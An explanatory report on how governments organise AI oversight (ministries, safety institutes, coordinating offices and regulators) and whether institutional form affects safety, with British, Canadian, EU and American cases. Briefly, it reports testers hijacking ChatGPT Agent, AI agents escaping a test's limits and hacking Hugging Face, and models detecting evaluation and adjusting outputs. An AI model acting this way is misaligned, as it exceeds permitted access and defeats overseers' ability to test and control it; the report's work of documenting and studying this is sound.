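# AI ministries, safety institutes and regulators: does institutional form affect safety?

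## The kinds of AI authority and what each may do

In 2017 the United Arab Emirates became the first country to appoint a minister for artificial intelligence. Some governments have since founded institutes that test AI models, and some run AI policy from the office of the president or prime minister. The European Union has an office that can fine the companies that build the models. Many countries have left AI to the regulators they already had for banks, medicines or personal data.

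An AI authority's institutional form is what kind of body it is, where it sits in government and whom it answers to. Its form is separate from its functions. Governments have roughly five functions to assign: promoting AI (attracting investment and spreading its use in public services), testing models, writing rules, enforcing those rules, and coordinating agencies whose work overlaps. A government can give all five to one body or spread them over a dozen, and a body's title is a poor guide to which ones it has.

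### Frontier models, evaluations and early access

Much of the worry about AI safety concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on top of it, so its useful and harmful capabilities carry over into those products. Legislators want a test that avoids arguments over what counts as capable, so they have used the amount of computation that goes into training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". A model trained with 5 × 10^25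 operations would therefore face the extra European duties but fall outside the Californian definition.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In red-teaming, testers attack the model as a hostile user would. In an uplift test, they measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Schwab and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which checks an existing claim, as an audit or a certificate does. They collected 136 provisions on evaluation or verification from the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment, in which the organisation under test does the testing.

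An outside body that wants to do better usually needs pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release, while the company can still change it or hold it back. The current American scheme rests on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may choose to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their wider release, according to *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The order does not require licensing or pre-clearance, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

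### Five kinds of body

An AI ministry is a minister or department named for AI and mainly responsible for it. It has political rank and usually a mandate to promote the industry. The Emirati minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, is carrying out a strategy to make his country a world leader in AI by 2031 and has made every ministry appoint a chief AI officer, according to the Nepali news site Ekantipur's *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026). Both tasks are about promoting and adopting AI. A minister can also propose a bill to the legislature, but until it passes, the title alone gives the minister little power over companies.

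A safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what frontier models can do, tries to break their safeguards and measures how much they improve what users can do. Schwab and colleagues note that companies choose which models to submit and that no act of parliament sets out the institute's duties and powers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works similarly. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

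A coordinating office is a unit, adviser or task force at the centre of government that steers several agencies. Trump announced one, an AI task force, in October 2026. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Curi (*Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026) also names Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, as a co-chair. The task force is meant to bring together the administration's scattered AI work and send the president recommendations. One of its first decisions was to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

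Such an office cannot simply issue orders to companies, and in the United States at least, part of the reason is constitutional. According to the *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, a unit inside the president's executive office could not regulate directly or make independent agencies follow its guidance. The memo also describes the first limit as an advantage, since it would leave rule-writing with the agencies that know their fields.

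A dedicated AI regulator has legal power to make or enforce rules written for AI. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the leading case for frontier models. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, and it gives the office powers to supervise models on the market and to impose fines. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions, and the AI Office was the only one that could act on what it found. (Their sample leaves out the United States and China.)

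A sectoral regulator already oversees one field and applies its existing powers to AI used there. In 2026 guidance, the Central Bank of the UAE told the financial institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. This is ordinary supervision of a bank's suppliers, and the central bank's authority comes from the licence, so the duty falls on the bank. The company that trained the model is affected only through its customers' demands, and may not be affected at all if none of its customers are banks.

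The table gives the usual pattern, to which there are exceptions in every row.

| | AI ministry | Safety institute | Coordinating office | Dedicated AI regulator | Sectoral regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes AI | Usually | Seldom | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Tests models | Seldom itself | Yes, its main task | No | Sometimes | Seldom; checks products and firms in its field |
| Writes rules | Drafts policy and bills | Voluntary guidance | Recommends | Yes, within its statute | Yes, for its field |
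| Enforces rules | Seldom | No | No | Yes | Yes, in its field |
| Coordinates agencies | Often | On technical questions | Yes, its main task | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Answers to | Head of government and legislature | A minister or parent department | President or prime minister | A minister, or a board or commission set by law | Usually a board set by law; sometimes a minister |
| Can compel a company | Not without a law | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes, if the company works in its field |

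### A short chronology

- **2017:** The UAE appoints its AI minister.
- **2023:** Britain founds the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind.
- **2024:** The United States opens its own AI Safety Institute. The European Commission sets up the AI Office, and the AI Act enters into force in August.
- **2025:** Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the American institute becomes CAISI in June. Canada, Kazakhstan and Albania create AI ministers during the year.
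- **June 2026:** Trump signs the order on early access. The UAE announces an authority that will take in public data, AI and other digital government work, as reported by Aldane, in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority*.
- **July 2026:** Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister, breaks up the technology department and appoints the country's first AI minister to attend Cabinet, as Stanciuc reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026).
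- **October 2026:** The American task force adopts its charter on the 15th, which starts a clock of 120 days. That takes it to mid-February 2027.
- **December 2026:** The task force's chairs and company leaders set the first deadlines under a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### Mixed systems and misleading names

Most countries combine forms. Britain now has four of the five, lacking only a dedicated AI regulator. Kanishka Narayan is the AI minister. An AI Taskforce at the centre of government directs strategy and spreads AI through the public sector. AISI tests models, and existing regulators continue to oversee their own fields. The competition authority, for example, has committed to monitoring partnerships in the market for large models.

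Even the reporting lines within such a system are hard to follow. Narayan leads the Taskforce, and Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, but Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The same announcement places AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, whereas the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published two days earlier, placed it in the Cabinet Office. The practical difference may be small, because the new office absorbs the core of the Cabinet Office. Either way, a body that tests models for danger is now housed alongside one whose stated purpose is growth and adoption.

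The United States has no AI ministry and no dedicated federal regulator. The task force coordinates, and the Commerce Department runs the voluntary model reviews. Private firms will do part of the checking. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Kupor told Curi that regulation might end up divided among several federal agencies, though he thought it was too early to know.

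Most public bodies that work on AI do not have AI in their title, although those that do attract most of the attention. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

The names of these institutions can mislead. The British Taskforce carries out policy, whereas the American task force has four months to recommend it. Narayan was already a minister for AI from September 2025, but in a junior post that also covered online safety and sat under the technology secretary, according to the Ukrainian news site ForUA's *В уряді Великобританії з'явився міністр з питань ШІ* (2026). Hungary's Artificial Intelligence Council sounds like an advisory panel but is the country's designated enforcer of the AI Act.

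Specialists also confuse safety institutes with regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the British and European safety institutes had established "direct oversight and review" of frontier models. That is a fair description of the EU's AI Office, but AISI has to ask developers for access. Schwab and colleagues count AISI among nine "dedicated AI regulators" but report that five of the nine, including AISI, have no enforcement powers. Under the definitions used here, those five are safety institutes, which leaves four regulators.

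Official statistics need the same caution. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 30 of 36 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. That figure concerns the state's own use of AI, not power over the companies that make it. It also combines bodies with very different roles. The OECD's examples include Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, which oversees public and private organisations under the AI Act, and the Czech Committee for AI, which advises, coordinates and publishes action plans.

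### Three design choices

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a natural experiment in institutional form, because it gives every member state the same task and lets each choose which body does it. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which monitors AI systems on the market and acts against risky ones, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI products. One body may do both jobs. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) sorts the states' early plans along three dimensions.

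The paper covers centralisation in the most detail. It calls a system centralised if a single government authority has a broad mandate, unified if there is a single independent authority, and fragmented if the work is spread over several authorities. Hungary is the clearest centralised case, with one council under the Minister of National Economy doing everything. Finland's proposed system is fragmented, with eleven market surveillance bodies, including the Safety and Chemicals Agency, the Energy Authority and the data protection supervisor. The only unified case the paper identifies is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

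States also had to decide whether to create a new body or extend an existing one. Hungary chose a new body, as did Poland, whose draft called it the Artificial Intelligence Development and Security Commission. Italy turned to its cybersecurity agency and Lithuania to its communications regulator. An existing agency can start sooner because it already has staff and procedures. A new one must first build its expertise, but it has no older mission to distract it.

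The remaining dimension is scope. A broad (or "horizontal") authority covers AI wherever people use it, as Poland's commission would. A narrow (or "vertical") one covers a single domain. In Finland, for example, the transport regulator would supervise AI in transport and the medicines agency would supervise AI in medicines. A broad scope makes it easier to apply the law consistently, but it requires one body to understand hospitals, banks and railways well enough to judge the AI in all of them.

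These dimensions are useful well beyond Europe, but the centralisation scale should separate the number of bodies from their independence from ministers. Italy and Lithuania both divide the work between two agencies, yet Italy counts as centralised and Lithuania as fragmented. The difference is that both Italian agencies answer to the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, whereas Lithuania's communications regulator is independent. A government can change the number of bodies without changing their independence, or the reverse, and which one it changes could matter a good deal for safety.

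Parisini and Dervishaj used bills, resolutions and official statements collected up to April 2025. By then, 19 of the 27 member states had taken no official legislative step to appoint an authority, and the bodies in the other eight were not yet fully working. Their scheme therefore classifies written designs for authorities, at a time when there was almost no enforcement to compare.

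## How an institution's form could change safety, and how to test it

A government body makes AI safer only if its work leads to less harm, or less risk of harm, than there would have been without it. Such a reduction is a safety outcome. A bigger budget, a published report or a completed test may help produce a safety outcome but is not itself one.

A new body affects safety through six steps. Politicians have to give the work priority and money. The body has to hire people who understand frontier models. Those people have to get access to a model and find a flaw in it. The company has to fix the flaw, or the government has to make a decision that deals with it. Lastly, the fix or decision has to prevent harm that would otherwise have happened.

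OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user, and how OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The case covers the chain from access to finding to fix, but we can only guess whether the fix prevented harm. Criminals might never have found the same route, or OpenAI's own staff might have closed it a week later, and in either case CAISI's work prevented little.

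### Which body is likely to fail at which step

| Body | Likely strong | Likely weak |
|---|---|---|
| AI ministry | Priority and money: a minister can argue for the budget | Expertise; the priority may also go to growth |
| Safety institute | Expertise and findings: testing is its main job | Action: it can usually only advise |
| Coordinating office | Priority, and quick decisions from the head of government | Expertise and findings: it has no testers of its own |
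| Dedicated AI regulator | Access and action, if its statute covers both | Expertise, if it cannot match the companies' pay |
| Sectoral regulator | Action within its field, and noticing harm there | Access: it sees the product but seldom the model underneath |

These are mostly inferences from each body's powers and staff, but research on older regulators supports some of them. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews that research. Officials may put more work into an analysis if a minister cannot easily overturn it, so some distance from politics should help expertise. It may also help regulators act. In the European Union, the more independent competition authorities investigated and punished more cases. In the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes under George W. Bush, agencies led by career officials scored higher than those led by political appointees.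 But political appointees have better access to politicians, which helps when a programme needs an advocate. These findings fit the table, where ministries are better at winning priority but worse places for technical work.

Depending on an annual budget makes any agency vulnerable. Many scholars think that having its own income, often from industry fees, protects an agency better than a rule against dismissing its head. Critics reply that fees invite capture, in which an agency's decisions gradually shift towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence that fees have this effect.

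Sectoral regulators are strong at the action step because of powers they already hold. Schwab and colleagues found that financial regulators' guidance contained far more than its share of the provisions that an authority could act on, partly because banks already report serious incidents to a named recipient by a deadline. The weakness is that existing duties still cover only the events they were written for. A bank that must report fraud might not report a model failure that doesn't involve fraud.

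Leadership can change what a body does while its form stays the same. Carrigan and Poole describe the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sues employers for discrimination. After President Ronald Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981, the commission's litigation fell almost at once, and it rose just as abruptly when the counsel left.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Body A is an expert safety institute on good terms with the companies. It gets access to a model 90% of the time. Given access, it finds a serious flaw 60% of the time, and it gets 30% of its findings acted on. Body B is a regulator with legal powers but fewer experts, and some companies resist its requests. Its rates are 60%, 40% and 80%. If each body faces models that all contain one serious flaw, the share of flaws it deals with is the product of its three rates:

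- Body A: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162
- Body B: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.192

A, the more expert body, prevents less. Hiring perfect testers would raise its result only to 0.27, but getting every finding acted on would raise it to 0.54. A government that responded to A's disappointing record by hiring more testers would therefore be spending money on the step that offers the smaller gain.

If the rates stayed the same, a merged body with A's access and testers and B's powers would score 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, more than twice what either body scores alone. But the rates may depend on one another, because companies may be less willing to volunteer models to a tester that can fine them. If access fell to 40%, the merged body would score 0.192, the same as B. A legal right of access would limit that loss, though companies might then share only what the law required.

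The multiplication also leaves out deterrence, because a body's powers may lead companies to fix flaws that it never examines. Canada's food inspection agency told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, that its power to order recalls is effective "because it is there". The agency had ordered only seven, according to CIDRAP's *GAO looks abroad for food-safety oversight lessons*, so judging the power by the number of recalls would make it look nearly useless.

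### The case for and against a central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to set out the general arguments for and against a central international body. They argue that a central body would have more political power and be more efficient, but would also be slow and brittle, and would find it hard to get strict terms widely accepted. They also say that whether parties can shop around for a convenient forum, and whether policies fit together, depends on how the institutions are designed.

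Of these arguments, efficiency carries over best to national government, because separate bodies must each hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes the same point about policing, where dozens of forces cannot each employ the few people who can design a sound evaluation of a general-purpose model or tell a real finding from a quirk of the test. This is a good argument for putting the testers in one body, but it does not show that the same body should write or enforce the rules.

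The argument from power applies only partly within a single country. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and no central environmental authority could settle the conflict. Within a country, a cabinet, legislature or court usually can. But a gap that no agency is responsible for is harder to notice than a conflict, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, lists closing such gaps as one advantage of a standalone agency. The drawbacks it lists include cost and the difficulty of recruiting staff.

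International agreements are slow largely because they need the parties' consent. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts in 1947, while the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. A national government with a majority can move much faster. It can also bind every company in its territory, so it mostly avoids the trade-off treaty-makers face between strict terms and wide membership. An institute that relies on voluntary access faces the same trade-off, because companies may refuse if it asks for too much.

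Brittleness is a more serious worry domestically. A central body gives lobbyists one target, and if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. Cihon and colleagues add that scattered authority can also be captured, since only powerful players can afford to send people to every forum. The largest AI companies can afford this, so dividing authority probably protects less against them than against smaller firms. It may also exhaust the charities and academics who would argue the other side.

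Cihon and colleagues conclude that design details matter more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed central body which nobody can change may be worse than fragmentation. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, also warns that new institutions are hard to alter. Yet Britain and the United States each renamed their safety institutes within two years of opening them. Lock-in is mainly a risk for statutory bodies, whose existence, duties and powers are set by an act of the legislature, because other bodies are easy to change, whether to correct them or to weaken them.

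### Why the evidence is weak

Comparisons of national AI policy seldom measure effects on safety. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) developed a method for comparing the policies of eight jurisdictions, but they state that it measures what the policies provide on paper, not enforcement success or outcomes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Whether a country has an AI institution is therefore a poor guide to how well it carries out those functions.

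Harm is hard to count. Fewer than 30% of those 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, so much of the harm may go unrecorded. Catastrophes are hard to compare because they are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under one institutional form and 2% under another. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% under the safer form and 82% under the other. A decade without a disaster would therefore provide almost no evidence about which form was more dangerous, and most of these bodies are only a few years old.

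Governments have had longer to answer this question in food safety, where harms are also far more common. According to GAO's *Experiences of Seven Countries in Consolidating Their Food Safety Systems* (2005), all seven put a single agency in the lead. GAO later looked at how countries measured the results of such reorganisations, and CIDRAP reported that none of those it examined had evaluated them comprehensively. One expert said that such an evaluation would require proving that something had not happened.

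Public concern about food was one of the seven countries' two main reasons for consolidating, so a country with a single agency may have had worse problems to begin with. Someone making a simple comparison of forms could wrongly attribute those problems to the agency. The same difficulty applies to AI bodies, because governments also choose them for reasons and start from very different positions. Prabhakar and colleagues cite private AI investment in 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. A government with the leading developers in its own country has leverage over them that other governments cannot gain by choosing a different institutional form.

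Central banks show that this problem persists even with good data. They have decades of records and a clear outcome, inflation, which is a simpler measure than any available for AI safety. Researchers broadly agree that countries with more independent central banks tend to have lower inflation. But Carrigan and Poole cite work showing that in OECD countries, low inflation often came before the government made its bank more independent. In developing countries, how often the bank's head changed was a better guide to real independence than the law was.

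### What researchers can measure instead

The middle of the chain is easier to observe than the end. Researchers can count the flaws a body finds, the fixes that follow and the releases a company delays or changes because of a test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends using evidence beyond directly observed harm, including modelling and historical comparison. It argues that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great harm. The analogy works better for dangerous models than for institutions, because nobody understands ministries nearly as well as physicists understand bombs.

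These intermediate measures are hard to interpret, because a rising count of flaws may mean better testers or worse models. To calculate rates like those in the example, researchers would also need to know how many requests for access companies refused and how many findings they ignored. Much of the public record consists of successes that the companies chose to describe. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, for instance, relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own statements that government testers had found new vulnerabilities. A low count can also mislead, because models may behave well only during the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that frontier models can detect that they are under evaluation, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their outputs.

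The UK government's guide to evaluating policy, the *Magenta Book* (2026), describes methods for testing a causal explanation of a single case without a control group. They can show whether a policy contributed to a change, but not precisely how much. In one of these methods, process tracing, evaluators look for evidence that would exist only if the explanation were true. Suppose the claim is that an institute's report led a company to make a fix. The claim is false if the report came after the fix, but showing that the report came first proves little. An entry in the company's engineering log that mentions the report would be much stronger evidence.

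*Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) explains how to put numbers on this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that the report caused the fix. A fix within a week is 90% likely if the report caused it and 30% likely if the company was already working on the problem. A quick fix then raises the probability that the report caused it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the log entry is 40% likely if the report caused the fix and 2% likely if the company was already working on it, finding the entry would raise the same even odds to about 0.95. These figures are made up, and in practice the answer would depend heavily on the evaluator's guesses.

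To compare many countries at once, the annex suggests qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that are associated with success and works best with about ten to fifty cases. Enough countries have AI bodies to try it, but it would be difficult to agree on which of them had succeeded.

Reorganisations offer another way to test the effect of form, since the country stays the same while the form changes. The *Magenta Book* says that a before-and-after comparison needs a clear date and trends on both sides of it, and that a comparison group which did not change makes it stronger. The renamings of 2025 and Britain's reorganisation of July 2026 have clear dates. But the models were improving throughout, so findings would probably have changed anyway. A second institute testing the same models could serve as the comparison group, unless the two shared so much of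 their work that their findings would change together.

American workplace safety offers a fairer test of institutional form than anything in AI. Officials in 21 states enforce safety rules that a federal agency enforces elsewhere, the rules vary little, and the division has barely changed since the 1970s. In *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, Morantz compared the two systems in the construction industry. State inspectors typically cited fewer violations and collected lower fines per violation. Federal enforcement was associated with fewer nonfatal injuries but more deaths, so a researcher who looked only at the injury figures would have concluded that the federal system was safer. More minor injuries may go unreported under the federal system, or each style of enforcement may be better at preventing a different kind of accident. Morantz could not tell which explanation was right.

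## AI ministers and ministries

A minister should help most with winning priority and money, the first of the six steps between founding a public body and preventing harm. A minister in cabinet can object to a colleague's plans and press the finance ministry for a bigger budget. A minister also gives legislators one person to question. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits that OpenAI had set for a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report about such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

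Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described the summer's incidents to Parliament, including one at AISI. He said that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, but did not say whether the voluntary commitments were enough.

A minister has no testers, however, and often no power over companies. Narayan relies on AISI for evidence, and AISI relies on the companies for access. When he announced new defences in October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he could only appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British protection in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a legal right of access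 to models and the lack of a power to stop one.

### Rank and staff

Omar Al Olama, who has held the Emirati post since October 2017, is a minister of state. His title now also covers the digital economy and remote work, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2025).

In Canada, Prime Minister Mark Carney gave Evan Solomon, a former political journalist, a full cabinet post in May 2025. Solomon has no department of his own, although Lin, in *Canada appoints first AI minister*, described his appointment as the creation of an AI ministry. Solomon instead uses the civil servants of the existing industry department, under the Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025). He is also responsible for a regional development agency in southern Ontario.

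President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan signed a decree on 18 September 2025 that turned the country's digital ministry into the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. He said that its head would rank as a deputy prime minister, according to the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus. The old ministry's work on innovation went to the science ministry, and the cabinet had to redistribute the staff.

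The French post is more junior. Clara Chappaz became secretary of state for AI and digital affairs in September 2024. That December she became a minister delegate, a rank below full minister, attached to the economy ministry. France set up an institute for evaluating AI in January 2025. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, so Chappaz did not control it alone.

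Britain's arrangement is the most divided. The government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists the AI minister, Narayan, as a minister of state in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member, unlike Louise Haigh and Jonathan Reynolds, who run his two departments. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, has the same grade and also works across two departments, but he is not listed as attending Cabinet. AI policy is therefore better represented in Cabinet than its minister's grade would suggest, though Haigh and Reynolds can still overrule him.

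### Growth and risk in the mandates

Most of these ministers' official duties and goals concern growth and adoption. The table includes South Korea's science ministry, which has no AI in its name but does much of the same work.

| Country | Rank | Growth and adoption | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Minister of state | World leadership in AI by 2031, training for 100,000 programmers, support for start-ups | A charter of principles that does not bind companies |
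| Canada | Full cabinet minister | Five of six pillars in the national strategy, including skills, computing and business growth | One pillar, covering privacy, online safety and AI safety research |
| Kazakhstan | Deputy prime minister | Using AI to modernise the economy, a supercomputing centre, digital public services | No part of the mission that the president announced |
| France | Minister delegate | Post attached to the economy ministry | Shared role in the evaluation institute |
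| Britain | Minister of state who attends Cabinet | Most of 14 listed duties | One duty plainly about risk: AISI |
| South Korea | Deputy prime minister | Research, training data, data centres, a national AI plan | Legal power to apply the AI Basic Act |

The Emirati programmers and the Kazakh supercomputer come from Ekantipur's survey of AI ministers. The British figure comes from the duties listed on the government's web page for *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Nine of the fourteen duties belong to the business department, including semiconductors, robotics and "AI Growth Zones", which are areas set aside for data centres. The five in the Cabinet Office include AISI but also public-sector use of AI. Two others, "AI policy" and "AI Strategy", could cover risk as well as growth.

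Britain has had a minister with AI in the title since March 2023, when Viscount Camrose took a junior post covering AI and intellectual property. Feryal Clark's post from 2024 to 2025, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government, had twelve duties, of which four concerned risk (AISI, AI regulation, AI transparency and ethics, and cybersecurity). Narayan's junior post from September 2025, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety), had six duties, of which two concerned risk (AISI and online safety). His present post has fourteen, of which one concerns risk. The share of duties plainly about risk thus fell from a third to about 7% as the minister's rank rose.

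Counting duties is a crude measure, since AISI and the Copyright Tribunal were both among the twelve in 2024, and AISI matters far more to safety. Regulation may also have been included under "AI policy". Even so, a government that had promoted its AI minister mainly because of risk would have had good reason to keep the word "regulation" in the job description.

Canada's mandate gives more attention to risk. Carney sent his whole cabinet a single mandate letter, so the nearest thing to a published mandate for Solomon is the national strategy of June 2026. Its first pillar is protecting Canadians, which includes strengthening national capabilities in AI safety. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) explains the purpose: "AI will only deliver on its promise if Canadians trust it." On this view, safety helps adoption,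 and the two goals conflict only when a precaution would slow adoption without increasing public trust.

The strategy also includes a plan to invest $50 million in the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to the privacy group FIPA. It is unclear how much of this money is new, because the 2024 federal budget had already promised the institute $50 million over five years, a year before Canada had an AI minister. It is therefore also unclear whether the minister won the institute more funding, as a minister is supposed to do.

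### Albania's software minister

In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to a software system, Diella, and assigned it to oversee public tenders to reduce corruption. Diella also answers citizens' questions on the government's web portal. Ekantipur reported that the opposition called the appointment a propaganda fantasy and said it would go to court.

Diella's appointment is a case of a government using AI, and it is no evidence about whether AI ministers make AI safer. Diella works on procurement, not AI policy. It cannot argue for a budget in cabinet or question a developer, and a human minister would have to answer to parliament if it misjudged a tender. The AI system that the UAE planned to make an advisory member of its cabinet from 2026 is also a case of a government using AI. According to The National, its purpose is to analyse decisions and give technical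 advice.

### What Canada obtained from OpenAI

The clearest case of an AI minister pressing a company for a safety change came after a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned the company, and he and three other ministers met its executives on 24 February. The government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, according to the Canadian news site The Logic.

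Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter setting out the company's commitments. OpenAI would create a direct point of contact for Canadian police, refer users in distress to local services, and get better at catching banned users who open new accounts, as the shooter had done. On 4 March Solomon also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

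The ministers clearly brought about some of this. O'Leary wrote that the police contact was at their request, and a company's written acknowledgement is good evidence of cause. The more important change was to the rule for deciding when to report a user to the police, and its timing suggests that the ministers did not prompt it. According to the letter, OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", before the shooting. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account that it banned in June 2025. The ministers did secure a promise of further work on the rule, which the company had already loosened.

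Solomon also said that Altman had agreed to review old cases under the new criteria and pass any serious ones to the police, a concession that was not in the letter. This might have been the most valuable promise, because it could have identified people who were still dangerous. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm it. The article also found that Altman's commitments closely resembled those in the letter.

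Solomon planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine a report from OpenAI on its new detection systems. On 10 April he said that the institute now had access to all of the company's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said that this process was not finished and that the institute was still working out what it would receive, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The minister was able to get OpenAI's chief executive on a call within weeks of the shooting, but the technical staff then had to negotiate for the information they needed to judge his promises.

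Canada also probably did not need an AI minister for any of this. The ministers of public safety, justice and culture were at the February meeting, and a contact point for the police is the public safety minister's responsibility. The culture minister, Marc Miller, was leading work on a promised online harms bill. Almost any government would have summoned OpenAI after such a massacre. Solomon's post may have helped more with the follow-up, since it gave one minister a reason to keep questioning OpenAI once the shooting was no longer in the news.

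Not everyone agrees that more reporting to the police is an improvement. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting thresholds could harm privacy, and compared them to having Google monitor people's emails. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, replied that chatbots are different because their makers design them to be agreeable and persuasive. Knowing how many of the extra reports turn out to be useful would help settle this, but only OpenAI or the police could provide that figure.

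### Other safety acts

Narayan set out his record in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, a social media ban for under-16s, and standing up to "the richest man in the world". He seems to have meant the dispute with Elon Musk's company X over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. The government could rely on Britain's Online Safety Act in that dispute, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces with large fines.

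All three achievements concern online safety. That was Narayan's brief as a junior minister, and it moved to another department when he began to attend Cabinet. The achievements show that a minister can reduce harm, especially when backed by a law and a regulator, but they provide little evidence of what the higher rank has added.

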